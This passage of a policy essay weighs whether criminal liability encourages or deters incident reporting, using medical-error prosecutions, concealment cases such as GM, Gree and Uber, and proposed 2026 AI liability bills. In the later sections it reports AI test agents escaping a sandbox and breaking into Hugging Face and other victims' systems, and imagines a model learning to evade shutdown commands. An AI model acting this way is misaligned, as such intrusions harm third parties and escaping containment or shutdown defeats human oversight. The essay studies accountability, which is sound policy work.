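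The prosecutions also did other harm. In December 2004 a woman bled to death after a caesarean section at Ono Hospital in Fukushima, because the placenta had grown into the wall of her womb. In February 2006 the police arrested her doctor, Katsuhiko Kato, the hospital's only obstetrician. Prosecutors argued that he should have removed the womb immediately, and also charged him with failing to report the death. In August 2008 a court acquitted him of both charges, finding that he had followed accepted practice.

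The arrest followed a prefectural inquiry that criticized Kato's decisions. Many Japanese doctors believe the inquiry blamed him partly so that an insurer would compensate the family. If so, a document written partly to settle a civil claim helped start a criminal case. A lawyer for an AI developer would worry that a frank technical report could do the same, and would consider that risk before approving one.

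Reports to the police had leveled off around 2004, and Starkey and Maeda's data show no obvious fall after the arrest. Doctors instead protected themselves by avoiding risky patients. In thousands of cases a year, ambulance crews had to try more than 11 hospitals before one would take the patient, and hospitals most often gave "difficulty of treatment" as the reason. An AI developer might likewise stop running the tests most likely to go wrong, including some that reveal dangerous capabilities. The public could then learn less even if the developer reported every incident.

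### Japan's gentler replacement

In October 2015 Japan introduced a separate system for learning from patient deaths. When a patient dies unexpectedly and treatment may be the cause, the head of the hospital must report the death to an independent center, investigate it and explain the findings to the family. The police are not involved, and the law sets no penalty for failing to report.

Japan's health ministry had expected between 1,300 and 2,000 reports a year. Hospitals and clinics have sent between 300 and 406 a year, including 375 in 2025, according to the Japan Medical Safety Research Organization's 2025 annual report, *医療事故調査・支援センター 2025年 年報*. After ten years, 81.3% of hospitals have never reported a death. Many of these are small and may have had nothing to report, but almost half of hospitals with 400 to 499 beds have never reported one either.

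The definition gives hospitals a lot of freedom, because a death counts only if the head of the hospital did not foresee it. When families asked the center to pass on their concerns, hospitals later reported the death in 26 of 239 cases. In 2025, expert panels that hospitals had consulted advised them to report 36 deaths. By the end of January 2026, the hospitals had reported 26 of these and were still deciding on some of the others. The American AI laws leave developers to make a similar judgment about near misses, with no outside panel to consult.

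Fear of lawsuits may also discourage reporting. Japanese law doesn't stop families from using a hospital's findings in court. *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation* (Ohira, Makita and Takao, 2025) found 13 civil judgments that cited such findings and no criminal ones. Families had usually submitted the findings, and in three judgments the court relied on them to establish negligence. That is few compared with more than 3,000 reports, although the database doesn't include every case and many disputes settle before judgment.

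Japan first prosecuted concealment without protecting those who reported, then introduced a reporting system without penalties. Prosecution led to many more reports than before, but it also led doctors to avoid dangerous work. The later system has produced far fewer reports than officials expected. The two systems collect different kinds of reports, so their totals aren't directly comparable, but removing the police clearly wasn't enough to make hospitals forthcoming.

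### Britain and the Bawa-Garba case

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician recently back from maternity leave, was covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed test results. She failed to recognize how ill Adcock was. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended two-year sentence.

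Professional discipline caused at least as much anger as the conviction. A tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

British trainee doctors write reflections on their mistakes as part of their education. Many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections to convict her, and some said they would stop writing honestly. The belief spread even though her defense organization said the jury had never seen the reflections. People's beliefs about the consequences of reporting can matter as much as the actual consequences, so an AI safe harbor would need to be simple enough for engineers to understand without a lawyer.

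The government asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review the law. His panel reported in June 2018 and recommended that the medical regulator lose both its power to demand reflective notes from doctors and its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. It did not recommend keeping the notes from criminal courts, because it thought prosecutors would rarely need them. A frank note could therefore still be used as evidence in the rare case that led to prosecution. The panel focused instead on professional discipline, which worries doctors more often.

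Incident reports from hospitals in England to a national database kept rising during the case and reached about two million a year by 2019. Nurses file many of these reports, so the total could hide a drop among doctors. As with Vaught, there is good evidence that the case frightened people, but no good evidence that it reduced reporting.

### Protecting the report or protecting the person

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals collect reports of errors and send them to an approved outside body, called a patient safety organization, which looks for patterns across hospitals. Courts, regulators and licensing boards generally can't obtain the reports, and a hospital may not punish an employee for making one in good faith.

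The protection has three gaps. It doesn't cover the patient's medical record or any other record the hospital keeps for another purpose. State courts have disagreed about how far it extends, particularly when state law also requires the hospital to keep or file the information, and Ohira and colleagues note that protection therefore varies by state. A judge can also release a report for a criminal case after reviewing it in private, if it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and holds information that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. LDM Law argues that the prospect of prosecution defeats the purpose of the privileges for error reports because they don't apply in criminal proceedings. The federal privilege does apply in those proceedings, but the exception covers much of what a nurse worried about prosecution would want to keep from a jury.

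By 2018, more than half of American hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. In the inspector general's second sample, from October of that year, hospitals missed half of the harm. The law's strong privilege had existed for 13 years, but staff were still failing to report, mostly because they didn't consider the events reportable. The law may have improved the quality of reports or kept reporting from being worse, but there is no comparable group of hospitals without it to test this.

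Denmark's patient safety law took effect in January 2004 and works more like its aviation law. It requires health workers to report adverse events. In return, a report can't lead to disciplinary action by the employer, sanctions by the health authorities or criminal penalties. Hospitals sent in several thousand reports in the first year, and the annual total passed 100,000 within a decade. Much of the later growth came from extending the duty to nursing homes, pharmacies and family doctors. There was no national count before 2004, so nobody can separate the effect of the protection from that of the new duty.

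The Danish protection covers the report, not the event, so prosecutors can still bring a case on other evidence. They did so against a junior doctor at Svendborg Hospital after a diabetic patient died in 2013. An appeal court convicted and fined the doctor, and Danish doctors protested in large numbers until the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2018. Use immunity of this kind would give an AI executive little protection if the company's logs were enough to prove the offense.

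In March 2024, partly in response to the Vaught case, Kentucky became the first state to give health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors, with exceptions for willful, malicious or intentional misconduct. The immunity applies whether or not the worker reports the error, so the law removes a reason to hide errors without adding a reason to disclose them. Nurses who fear losing their jobs over an error still have that reason to hide it.

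### Apologies and lawsuits

A report to a regulator doesn't tell the patient anything. Hospitals have tested whether admitting a mistake directly to the victim brings more lawsuits.

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries quickly, tell patients what it had found, and offer compensation when its care had been at fault. It defended care that it considered sound. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared its claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change:

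| Monthly average per 100,000 patient visits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

Claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by almost two-thirds. The hospital also resolved claims faster and spent less on compensation and lawyers. These results come from one hospital system without a control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may explain only part of the decline. But admitting fault evidently did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared.

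Most American states have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice suit. Only a minority of these laws also protect an admission of fault, so in most states a patient can still use a statement like "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong drug" as evidence.

The evidence on apology laws is mixed. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that they led to faster settlements and smaller payments in cases of severe injury. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi later studied a national malpractice insurer's records and found no substantial benefit for surgeons. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws made a lawsuit more likely and raised the average payment. One explanation is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would otherwise have missed, and surgical patients are more likely to know already that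 something has gone wrong.

Michigan gave patients an explanation and, when it was at fault, money. An apology law provides neither, and an apology made under one may only alert patients that they have grounds to sue. An AI developer that notifies a victim and offers to pay for repairs might therefore face fewer lawsuits than one that sends a carefully worded expression of regret. Payment can't settle a criminal case in the same way, because the state decides whether to prosecute. A chief executive facing personal charges could fully compensate the victim and still have given prosecutors the evidence they needed.

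## Executives prosecuted for hiding a danger

Under some American laws, executives can go to prison for hiding a danger, while the danger itself leads only to recalls, fines and lawsuits. An executive can therefore avoid the risk of prison under such a law by reporting truthfully. In the reporting inequality, the criminal part of S is zero and K is large.

Reporting still brings the recall and the lawsuits. Suppose an executive loses 20 in bonuses and reputation from these whenever the danger becomes known. If an unreported danger has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, reporting is the better choice only if K exceeds 180. If the chance is one in two, K only has to exceed 20. Most executives would give up a great deal to avoid a few years in prison, but K also depends on the odds that prosecutors will bring a case. Under consumer product law, those odds were close to zero for decades.

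### Misleading the car-safety regulator

In the summer of 2000, Firestone tires were coming apart on Ford Explorers, and regulators eventually linked the failures to more than 200 deaths. Ford had already replaced tires in Saudi Arabia without telling the American regulator, because no law required it to. Congress responded that autumn with the TREAD Act, which requires carmakers to report much more and punishes people who deceive the regulator.

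The criminal provision raises the maximum sentence under section 1001, the false-statements offense, from five years to fifteen. The U.S. Code, under *Criminal Penalties*, limits the provision to vehicle defects that have caused death or serious bodily injury. Prosecutors must also prove that the person acted "with the specific intention of misleading the Secretary" of Transportation.

People can avoid this penalty if they did not know that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident and if they correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §30170*. The Transportation Department's rule sets that time at 30 days.

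Suppose an executive has signed a misleading report. The penalty for concealment is 100 units, the truth has a one-in-ten chance of coming out if the executive stays quiet, and a late confession would lead to a conviction half the time. On day 20, before the deadline, correcting the report carries no criminal penalty and staying quiet carries an expected penalty of 10, so the executive corrects it. On day 31, after the deadline, correcting it carries an expected penalty of 50, so the executive stays quiet. The deadline encourages quick corrections but discourages late ones, which is a problem when a company needs months to work out what went wrong. Partly reducing the penalty for late corrections would preserve some of the incentive to make them.

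The safe harbor gives the least protection to the people regulators most need to hear from. An executive who knows that a defect is killing drivers can't be sure of meeting the first condition. As written, the safe harbor also removes only the fifteen-year penalty, so a cautious lawyer would warn that prosecutors might still bring an ordinary false-statements charge.

Under *49 U.S.C. § 30170*, the Attorney General can bring a case only if the Transportation Secretary asks. The department that depends on carmakers' reports can therefore decide whether a prosecution would discourage so much reporting that it isn't worth bringing. But an executive tempted to stay silent may also see the requirement as one more obstacle to being charged.

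General Motors stayed silent about a fatal defect while this law was in force. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. By the spring of 2012 some employees knew that this could kill people. Carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but GM waited until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with concealing facts from the regulator under section 1001 itself. GM paid $900 million under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction, and prosecutors charged no executives.

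Over about 11 years, Honda failed to send the regulator 1,729 claims of death or injury. In 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million in civil penalties for this and other reporting failures. Honda blamed data-entry and coding errors and an overly narrow reading of the rule. If that explanation is right, nobody was trying to mislead the regulator, so the threat of prison could have done little.

### The Gree dehumidifiers

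The Consumer Product Safety Act covers thousands of household products. Companies that make, import or distribute them must "immediately" tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about defects that could create a substantial hazard. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, individual directors, officers and agents have the same duty. Knowingly and willfully failing to report is a crime. Congress passed the act in 1972, and in November 2023 Charley Loh and Simon Chu became the first executives convicted of this crime.

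Loh was chief executive and Chu was chief administrative officer of Gree USA and a second California company, both of which they partly owned. The companies imported dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree. Some of the machines overheated and caught fire.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) describes what Loh and Chu knew. By July 2012 Loh knew about the danger and was warning that the products should be recalled. In the following weeks he and Chu gave other company officers copies of the regulator's recall handbook and discussed the civil and criminal liability they could face for withholding what they knew. On September 19 they met representatives of the manufacturer, confirmed what was causing the fires, and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

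They kept selling the dehumidifiers with false safety certifications. Customers and insurers continued to report fires, an outside test confirmed the hazard, and their lawyer told them they had to report it. When they finally reported it in March and April 2013, they left out the defects they had known about for months.

This is the prosecution's account, and the jury accepted enough of it to convict both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC. It acquitted them of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38, and fined them $12,000 and $5,000. Prosecutors had sought ten years for Loh. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The Gree companies had earlier agreed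 to a $91 million criminal settlement. Recall notices linked the companies' dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

Loh and Chu considered the penalty for silence and still did not report the danger. Discovery was fairly likely, since customers and insurers were already complaining. Suppose they put the probability of discovery, p, at 0.8 and the cost of a recall at 100. Silence then has a lower expected cost than reporting only if K, the added penalty for silence, is below 25. Either they thought prosecutors would never charge them, or several more months of sales seemed worth the risk. Expecting no charges would have been reasonable in 2012, because in 40 years no executive had gone to prison for failing to report a dangerous product. Even in their case, almost 13 years passed between the September meeting and the sentences.

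The convictions should have made K more believable to other executives. It is hard to tell whether companies now report more, because the usual statistics count recalls and public warnings, which also depend on how aggressive the regulator is. According to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), annual recalls rose by nearly 93% between 2021 and 2025, but that period began well before the verdict. According to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025), the CPSC also issued 63 warnings in 2024 after companies refused a recall, up from 38 the year before, and companies that refuse a recall don't seem very afraid of prosecution.

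The chance of being caught may have fallen, which would limit the effect of larger penalties. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the CPSC had about 545 employees in the 2024 fiscal year and requested funding for only 459 in 2026. By April 2026, only one of its five commissioner seats was filled. LexBlog reports that civil settlements have become rarer over the past decade, although the median penalty rose from about $7.2 million to more than $9.3 million.

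Prosecutors still use the act. In April 2026, a court fined Royal Sovereign, an importer of air conditioners, $8 million after the company admitted willfully failing to report a dangerous defect, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). Because the penalty fell on the company, the case is little guide to an executive's risk of prison.

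### Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company over the 2014 theft of drivers' data, and Sullivan testified to the agency about Uber's security.

In October 2016 hackers got in again in much the same way and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. According to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court's opinion, Sullivan's team then had Uber pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data.

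After Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan gave him a false account of the breach. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach to the public.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025. The government later agreed with Sullivan that obstruction requires a link between the conduct and the official proceeding, but it opposed Supreme Court review, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026, in its *Order List* (2026).

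Sullivan argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he had a personal duty to give the FTC the information. The appeals court didn't decide this, because Uber admitted that it had a duty to disclose, and a person who willfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty without personally having it. At an AI developer, the reporting duty usually belongs to the company, but an executive who blocks a report during a federal investigation could still face an obstruction charge. The offense applies only when a federal proceeding is pending.

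Misprision would be harder to use against an AI executive. Prosecutors had to show that the Uber hackers had committed a felony, and one of them had pleaded guilty. If an AI agent breaks into a system and no human intended it to, there may be no felony to conceal.

Being hacked was not a crime, so the criminal part of S was again zero for Sullivan. By reporting the breach, he risked his standing as the expert who had just vouched for Uber's security. And p was substantial, because the hackers and a group of Uber employees knew what had happened. Khosrowshahi had taken no part in the cover-up, so he could disclose it without incriminating himself, whereas joining it would have exposed him to prosecution. Prosecutors later agreed not to charge Uber, partly because its new management had disclosed the breach.

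We can't tell from either prosecution how often concealment penalties work, because both involve people whom the threat failed to deter. Executives who report a defect because they fear prison don't appear in court records. But the two cases do suggest that knowing about the law isn't enough to deter concealment. Loh and Chu had discussed their criminal liability, and Sullivan had been a computer crime prosecutor.

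### What security chiefs say

Sullivan's conviction alarmed other chief information security officers. In late 2024 the security company BlackFog surveyed more than 500 people who make technology decisions at British and American organizations. Some 70% said that cases of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the security chief's job, according to Security Magazine's *70% of cybersecurity leaders influenced by personal liability concerns* (2024). ITPro reported that about a third called the trend a no-win situation, in which security chiefs face trouble at work if they report failings and prosecution if they don't.

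The worry has grown since. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that 78% of CISOs in a 2026 survey by Splunk, a software company, were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Worry about liability for the incidents themselves, unlike worry about liability for hiding them, gives a CISO a reason to keep quiet. Sullivan's crime was the cover-up, but if CISOs believe he was punished for being hacked, his case could discourage the disclosure it should encourage.

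Other surveys suggest that a lot of information never leaves the security team. SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* says that nearly half of the security leaders surveyed by VikingCloud, another security company, had withheld a "material" incident from their board or executives in the past year. About 40% feared punishment from their own leaders, as many hospital staff do, and 44% cited worries about money or reputation. Lawyers cautioned that the survey was narrow and lacked basic details about the companies.

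Pressure from above may also have increased. Bitdefender, which sells security software, found that 69% of CISOs had been told to keep a breach confidential, up from 42% two years earlier, CSO Online reported. Some of these instructions may have been lawful, because companies don't have to disclose every breach. But both surveys came after Sullivan's conviction, and one would not expect this rise if the case had scared employers into openness. Bitdefender's Martin Zugec suggested that the rise reflects a change in ransomware attacks, which used to lock up a company's files and so were hard to hide. Many attackers now just steal data. On that account, p in the inequality has fallen, which makes silence more attractive even if K has risen.

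All these surveys come from companies that sell security products and benefit when security chiefs are worried. None compares what people reported to the authorities before and after the conviction.

### Not knowing, and not writing it down

A penalty for concealment applies only to executives who know of an incident, so it discourages them from investigating and could also lead them to make sure nobody writes bad news down.

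In 2008 GM gave employees a presentation that listed words to avoid in writing, including "defect". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the ignition switch, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. He also found that top executives did not learn of the defect until shortly before the recall, so an offense of intentionally misleading the regulator could hardly apply to them. But GM's lawyers had far more reason to worry about injury lawsuits than about prison, so these habits are weak evidence against concealment offenses in particular.

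In a survey reported in Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, 27% of security chiefs said they protected themselves by leaving it to another department, such as legal or compliance, to decide when a breach had officially occurred. That may be sensible, since lawyers understand reporting thresholds better than engineers do. But it also takes the decision away from the people who know the facts and gives it to people who can say they weren't told everything.

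Personal liability can also produce better records. Splunk's *The Personal Impact of Compliance on CISOs in 2025* advises security chiefs to document their compliance work carefully. An engineer who warns the chief executive by email can later prove it, but the same email undermines the chief executive's defense of ignorance. The engineer therefore has a reason to put warnings in writing, while the chief executive has a reason to discourage it.

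The usual reply to the problem of ignorance is that courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which it borrowed the idea from criminal law. A person is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. In that case, a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court ruled that this was equivalent to knowing about the patent.

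If engineers tell a chief executive that an agent has probably entered a customer's servers, and the executive orders them to stop looking, that would probably meet the test. An executive who refuses to pay for monitoring probably wouldn't meet it, because that executive doesn't believe any particular incident has happened. The doctrine therefore deters people from ignoring a warning much better than it deters them from making sure they never receive one. It also helps less with the TREAD Act offense, because blindness can substitute for knowledge but doesn't prove an intention to mislead.

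For civil penalties, the Consumer Product Safety Act treats companies as knowing whatever they would have learned by taking due care, so ignorance is no defense if a reasonable company would have investigated. This standard would be hard to apply to AI until there is agreement on what a reasonable developer should test for.

The TREAD Act also requires carmakers to send the car-safety regulator regular figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not anyone at the company thinks a defect exists. Executives can't avoid this duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The figures are useful only if someone reads them, however, and the regulator considered investigating the GM cars in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

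An AI law could similarly require developers to count every time an agent got past a restriction, however trivial it seemed. But carmakers hear about crashes from customers and insurers without looking for them, while many AI incidents leave traces only in the developer's own systems. OpenAI had not run its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a count based on that system's alerts would have missed the escape.

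## Bills that would expose AI executives to prosecution

An executive can avoid a concealment offense by telling the truth. That no longer works if the law punishes a developer for what its model did, or for building the model at all, because a truthful report may then describe the crime. Several proposals from 2026 would do this:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend federal hacking law to AI agents.
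- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to imprison people who try to get around the ban.
- Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, has designed an offense for companies that fail to prevent their AI from doing serious harm.
- Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to punish companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes.

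None of these is law, and only the two congressional bills seem able to send an executive to prison.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | State of mind | Lower penalty for self-reporting | Would a report supply evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Knowledge, recklessness or negligence, depending on the account | None announced | Yes, on almost every point |
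| Sanders and Casar | Any person or company | Violating or evading the ban | Probably intent | None announced | Yes, if it reveals a banned capability |
| Slabe | The company | Serious harm caused by its AI | None, but reasonable precautions are a defense | None proposed | Yes, for both sides |
| Florida | Companies with "practical control" of the AI | Helping a user commit a crime | Unclear | None announced | Yes, especially chat logs |

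### Why hacking law fits AI agents badly

The broadest offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Johnson notes that an OpenAI employee who had broken into Hugging Face to copy the answers to a test would almost certainly face charges. But the agents did the hacking, and a court would not recognize intent in them. Nobody at OpenAI hacked anyone or told the agents to do it, and the company had tried to contain them.

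Charging the company doesn't solve this problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* points out that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", so prosecutors still have to find a guilty person. Accomplice and conspiracy charges are no easier, because they require deliberate participation in the crime, as Just Security explains.

Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around the intent requirement in the part of the act that covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage". They think prosecutors could call a company reckless if it turned off a capable model's safeguards while the test environment was still connected to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

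Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He hadn't meant to crash anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay in their test environment. The case would help prosecutors against a developer that sent agents into other people's systems and then lost control of them, but much less against one whose agents escaped.

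Above the Law doubts that OpenAI was even reckless. It compares the company's test to a crash test with the brakes removed and notes that developers routinely remove safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability.

President Trump's June order to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI doesn't change any of this, because only Congress can remove an element from a federal crime. Britain may have a similar gap. Its hacking law dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should itself be an offense.

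### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley announced the bill the day before the September 30 Senate hearing on rogue agents. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described it on October 2 as a plan, but Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* reported that the senators had already introduced it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

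News reports also differ on the state of mind the bill requires. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, says operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. It says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) instead describes liability for "reckless design" by AI companies and "reckless deployment" by users.

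The two descriptions could lead to opposite verdicts on the Hugging Face breach. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and OpenAI could reply that it built a sandbox because it took the risk seriously. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and OpenAI knew its models might be able to hack because it was testing how well they could. Under that standard, the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI has conceded that it did not run its monitoring system on these tests.

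Under the negligence version, every frontier developer would probably always meet the knowledge requirement, because they all measure their models' hacking abilities and state laws require the large ones to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer could avoid creating this evidence by testing less, but it would then fall under "should have known", since a reasonable developer would have tested. This is one advantage of negligence over a standard that requires actual knowledge, under which executives benefit from not investigating risks.

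Murphy said that executives could face jail if their companies' products cause damage, according to 葉. Making "developers" liable wouldn't be enough to do this, because a developer is normally a company. The bill would cover executives if it defined developers or operators to include the individuals who direct the work, or if it adopted the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Otherwise prosecutors would have to charge an executive as an accomplice and prove intent, which is the problem the bill is supposed to solve. The engineer who started the agent might be easier to charge than the chief executive, because "operator" describes the engineer's job.

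According to the same account, the bill would also let state attorneys general prosecute. That would make q, the chance that a report leads to punishment, much harder to estimate. If each of the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August had a 5% chance of bringing charges after a report, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 54%. In practice they coordinate, so the chance would be lower, but a federal promise of leniency wouldn't bind any of them.

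The sponsors have announced no reduced penalty for companies that report. The Justice Department's general policy on self-reported corporate crime would presumably apply, but it protects only companies, not their executives. A report would also give prosecutors most of what they need, including whose AI agent was involved. Hugging Face had detailed logs of the attack but didn't know for days whose agent was responsible.

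Such a law could discourage disclosures like Anthropic's. Anthropic found its three intrusions after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review old test transcripts, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to Cohen and colleagues. If the bill had been in force, the review would have turned two unnoticed intrusions into potential criminal cases, and a cautious lawyer might have advised the company not to open the transcripts.

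### Twenty years for building a banned model

According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the bill would punish attempts to violate or circumvent its "pauses and prohibitions", rather than incidents. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar announced the bill before releasing its full text.

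Under this bill, a developer could be guilty of a crime for building a banned model even if the model never harmed anyone, but not for harm caused by a permitted model, such as shutting down a hospital. The bill would therefore affect disclosures of dangerous capabilities more than disclosures of accidents.

A routine evaluation might reveal that a model has learned to evade shutdown commands. The bill would create an agency to supervise the removal of such capabilities. If having the model already violates the ban, an executive who tells the agency about it is confessing to a crime that could bring 20 years in prison. But crimes of attempt normally require intent, and a developer that discovered the capability by accident didn't intend to break the ban. It would commit a crime only if it hid the model or continued to develop it. On that reading, the bill works like a concealment offense,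 and the executive's safest course is to report at once.

The sponsors' summary suggests the second reading, since it refers to attempts and circumvention. Executives facing 20 years in prison would want that reading written into the statute. The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage of development, which would raise p, the chance that a hidden capability is discovered.

### Slabe's offense of failing to prevent harm

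*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offense that would not require proof of intent. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, including a test like OpenAI's. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

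The proposal is modeled on a 2023 British law on failing to prevent fraud. Under that law, a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organization proves that its prevention procedures were reasonable. Slabe wants the company to bear this burden of proof because the company holds the evidence.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system like an employee and attribute its conduct to the company. Slabe objects that the company would then be guilty however good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behavior, and proving that pattern could be slow and expensive.

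The offense Slabe proposes applies only to the company. A conviction might ruin executives' careers but couldn't send them to prison, so it would distort their decisions less than personal liability would. The offense also doesn't cover near misses, which fall below its harm threshold. Reporting one would therefore carry no immediate criminal risk, though prosecutors could later cite the report to show that the company knew its precautions were weak.

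Placing the burden of proof on the company also gives it a reason to keep safety records. A company whose employees avoided taking notes at safety meetings, as some did at General Motors, would struggle to prove that it had been careful. Cohen and colleagues already advise AI companies to record the risk assessment and who approved it whenever they weaken a model's safeguards, because that record can rebut a charge of recklessness.

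But prosecutors first have to prove that the company's system caused the harm, which is harder when logs are missing. If the victim can't tell whose AI agent was involved, the company may prevent a trial by staying silent.

### Florida's proposal and the laws already in force

On September 8, Uthmeier announced the Florida proposal, which FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) called "sweeping". Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that it is aimed at corporations. It targets companies with "practical control" over an AI system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties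 for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

Every frontier developer would meet a practical control test, because it requires only power. If the law required nothing more, a company would be guilty whenever its chatbot helped a criminal, even if the company had trained the model carefully. The legislature would have to choose a standard between practical control alone and the intent required for traditional aiding and abetting.

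After a shooting, a company would gain little by staying silent, because the police already know about the crime and can get a warrant for the chat logs. The threat of prosecution is more likely to discourage companies from warning the police before a crime. A company that reports a user who seems to be planning an attack may be handing over a conversation in which its own chatbot gave advice. Uthmeier is already investigating OpenAI, so a Florida lawyer would take that risk seriously.

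Congress is also considering criminal penalties for chatbot companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed Sen. Josh Hawley's GUARD Act on April 30, according to his *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill would penalize companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, or encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence.

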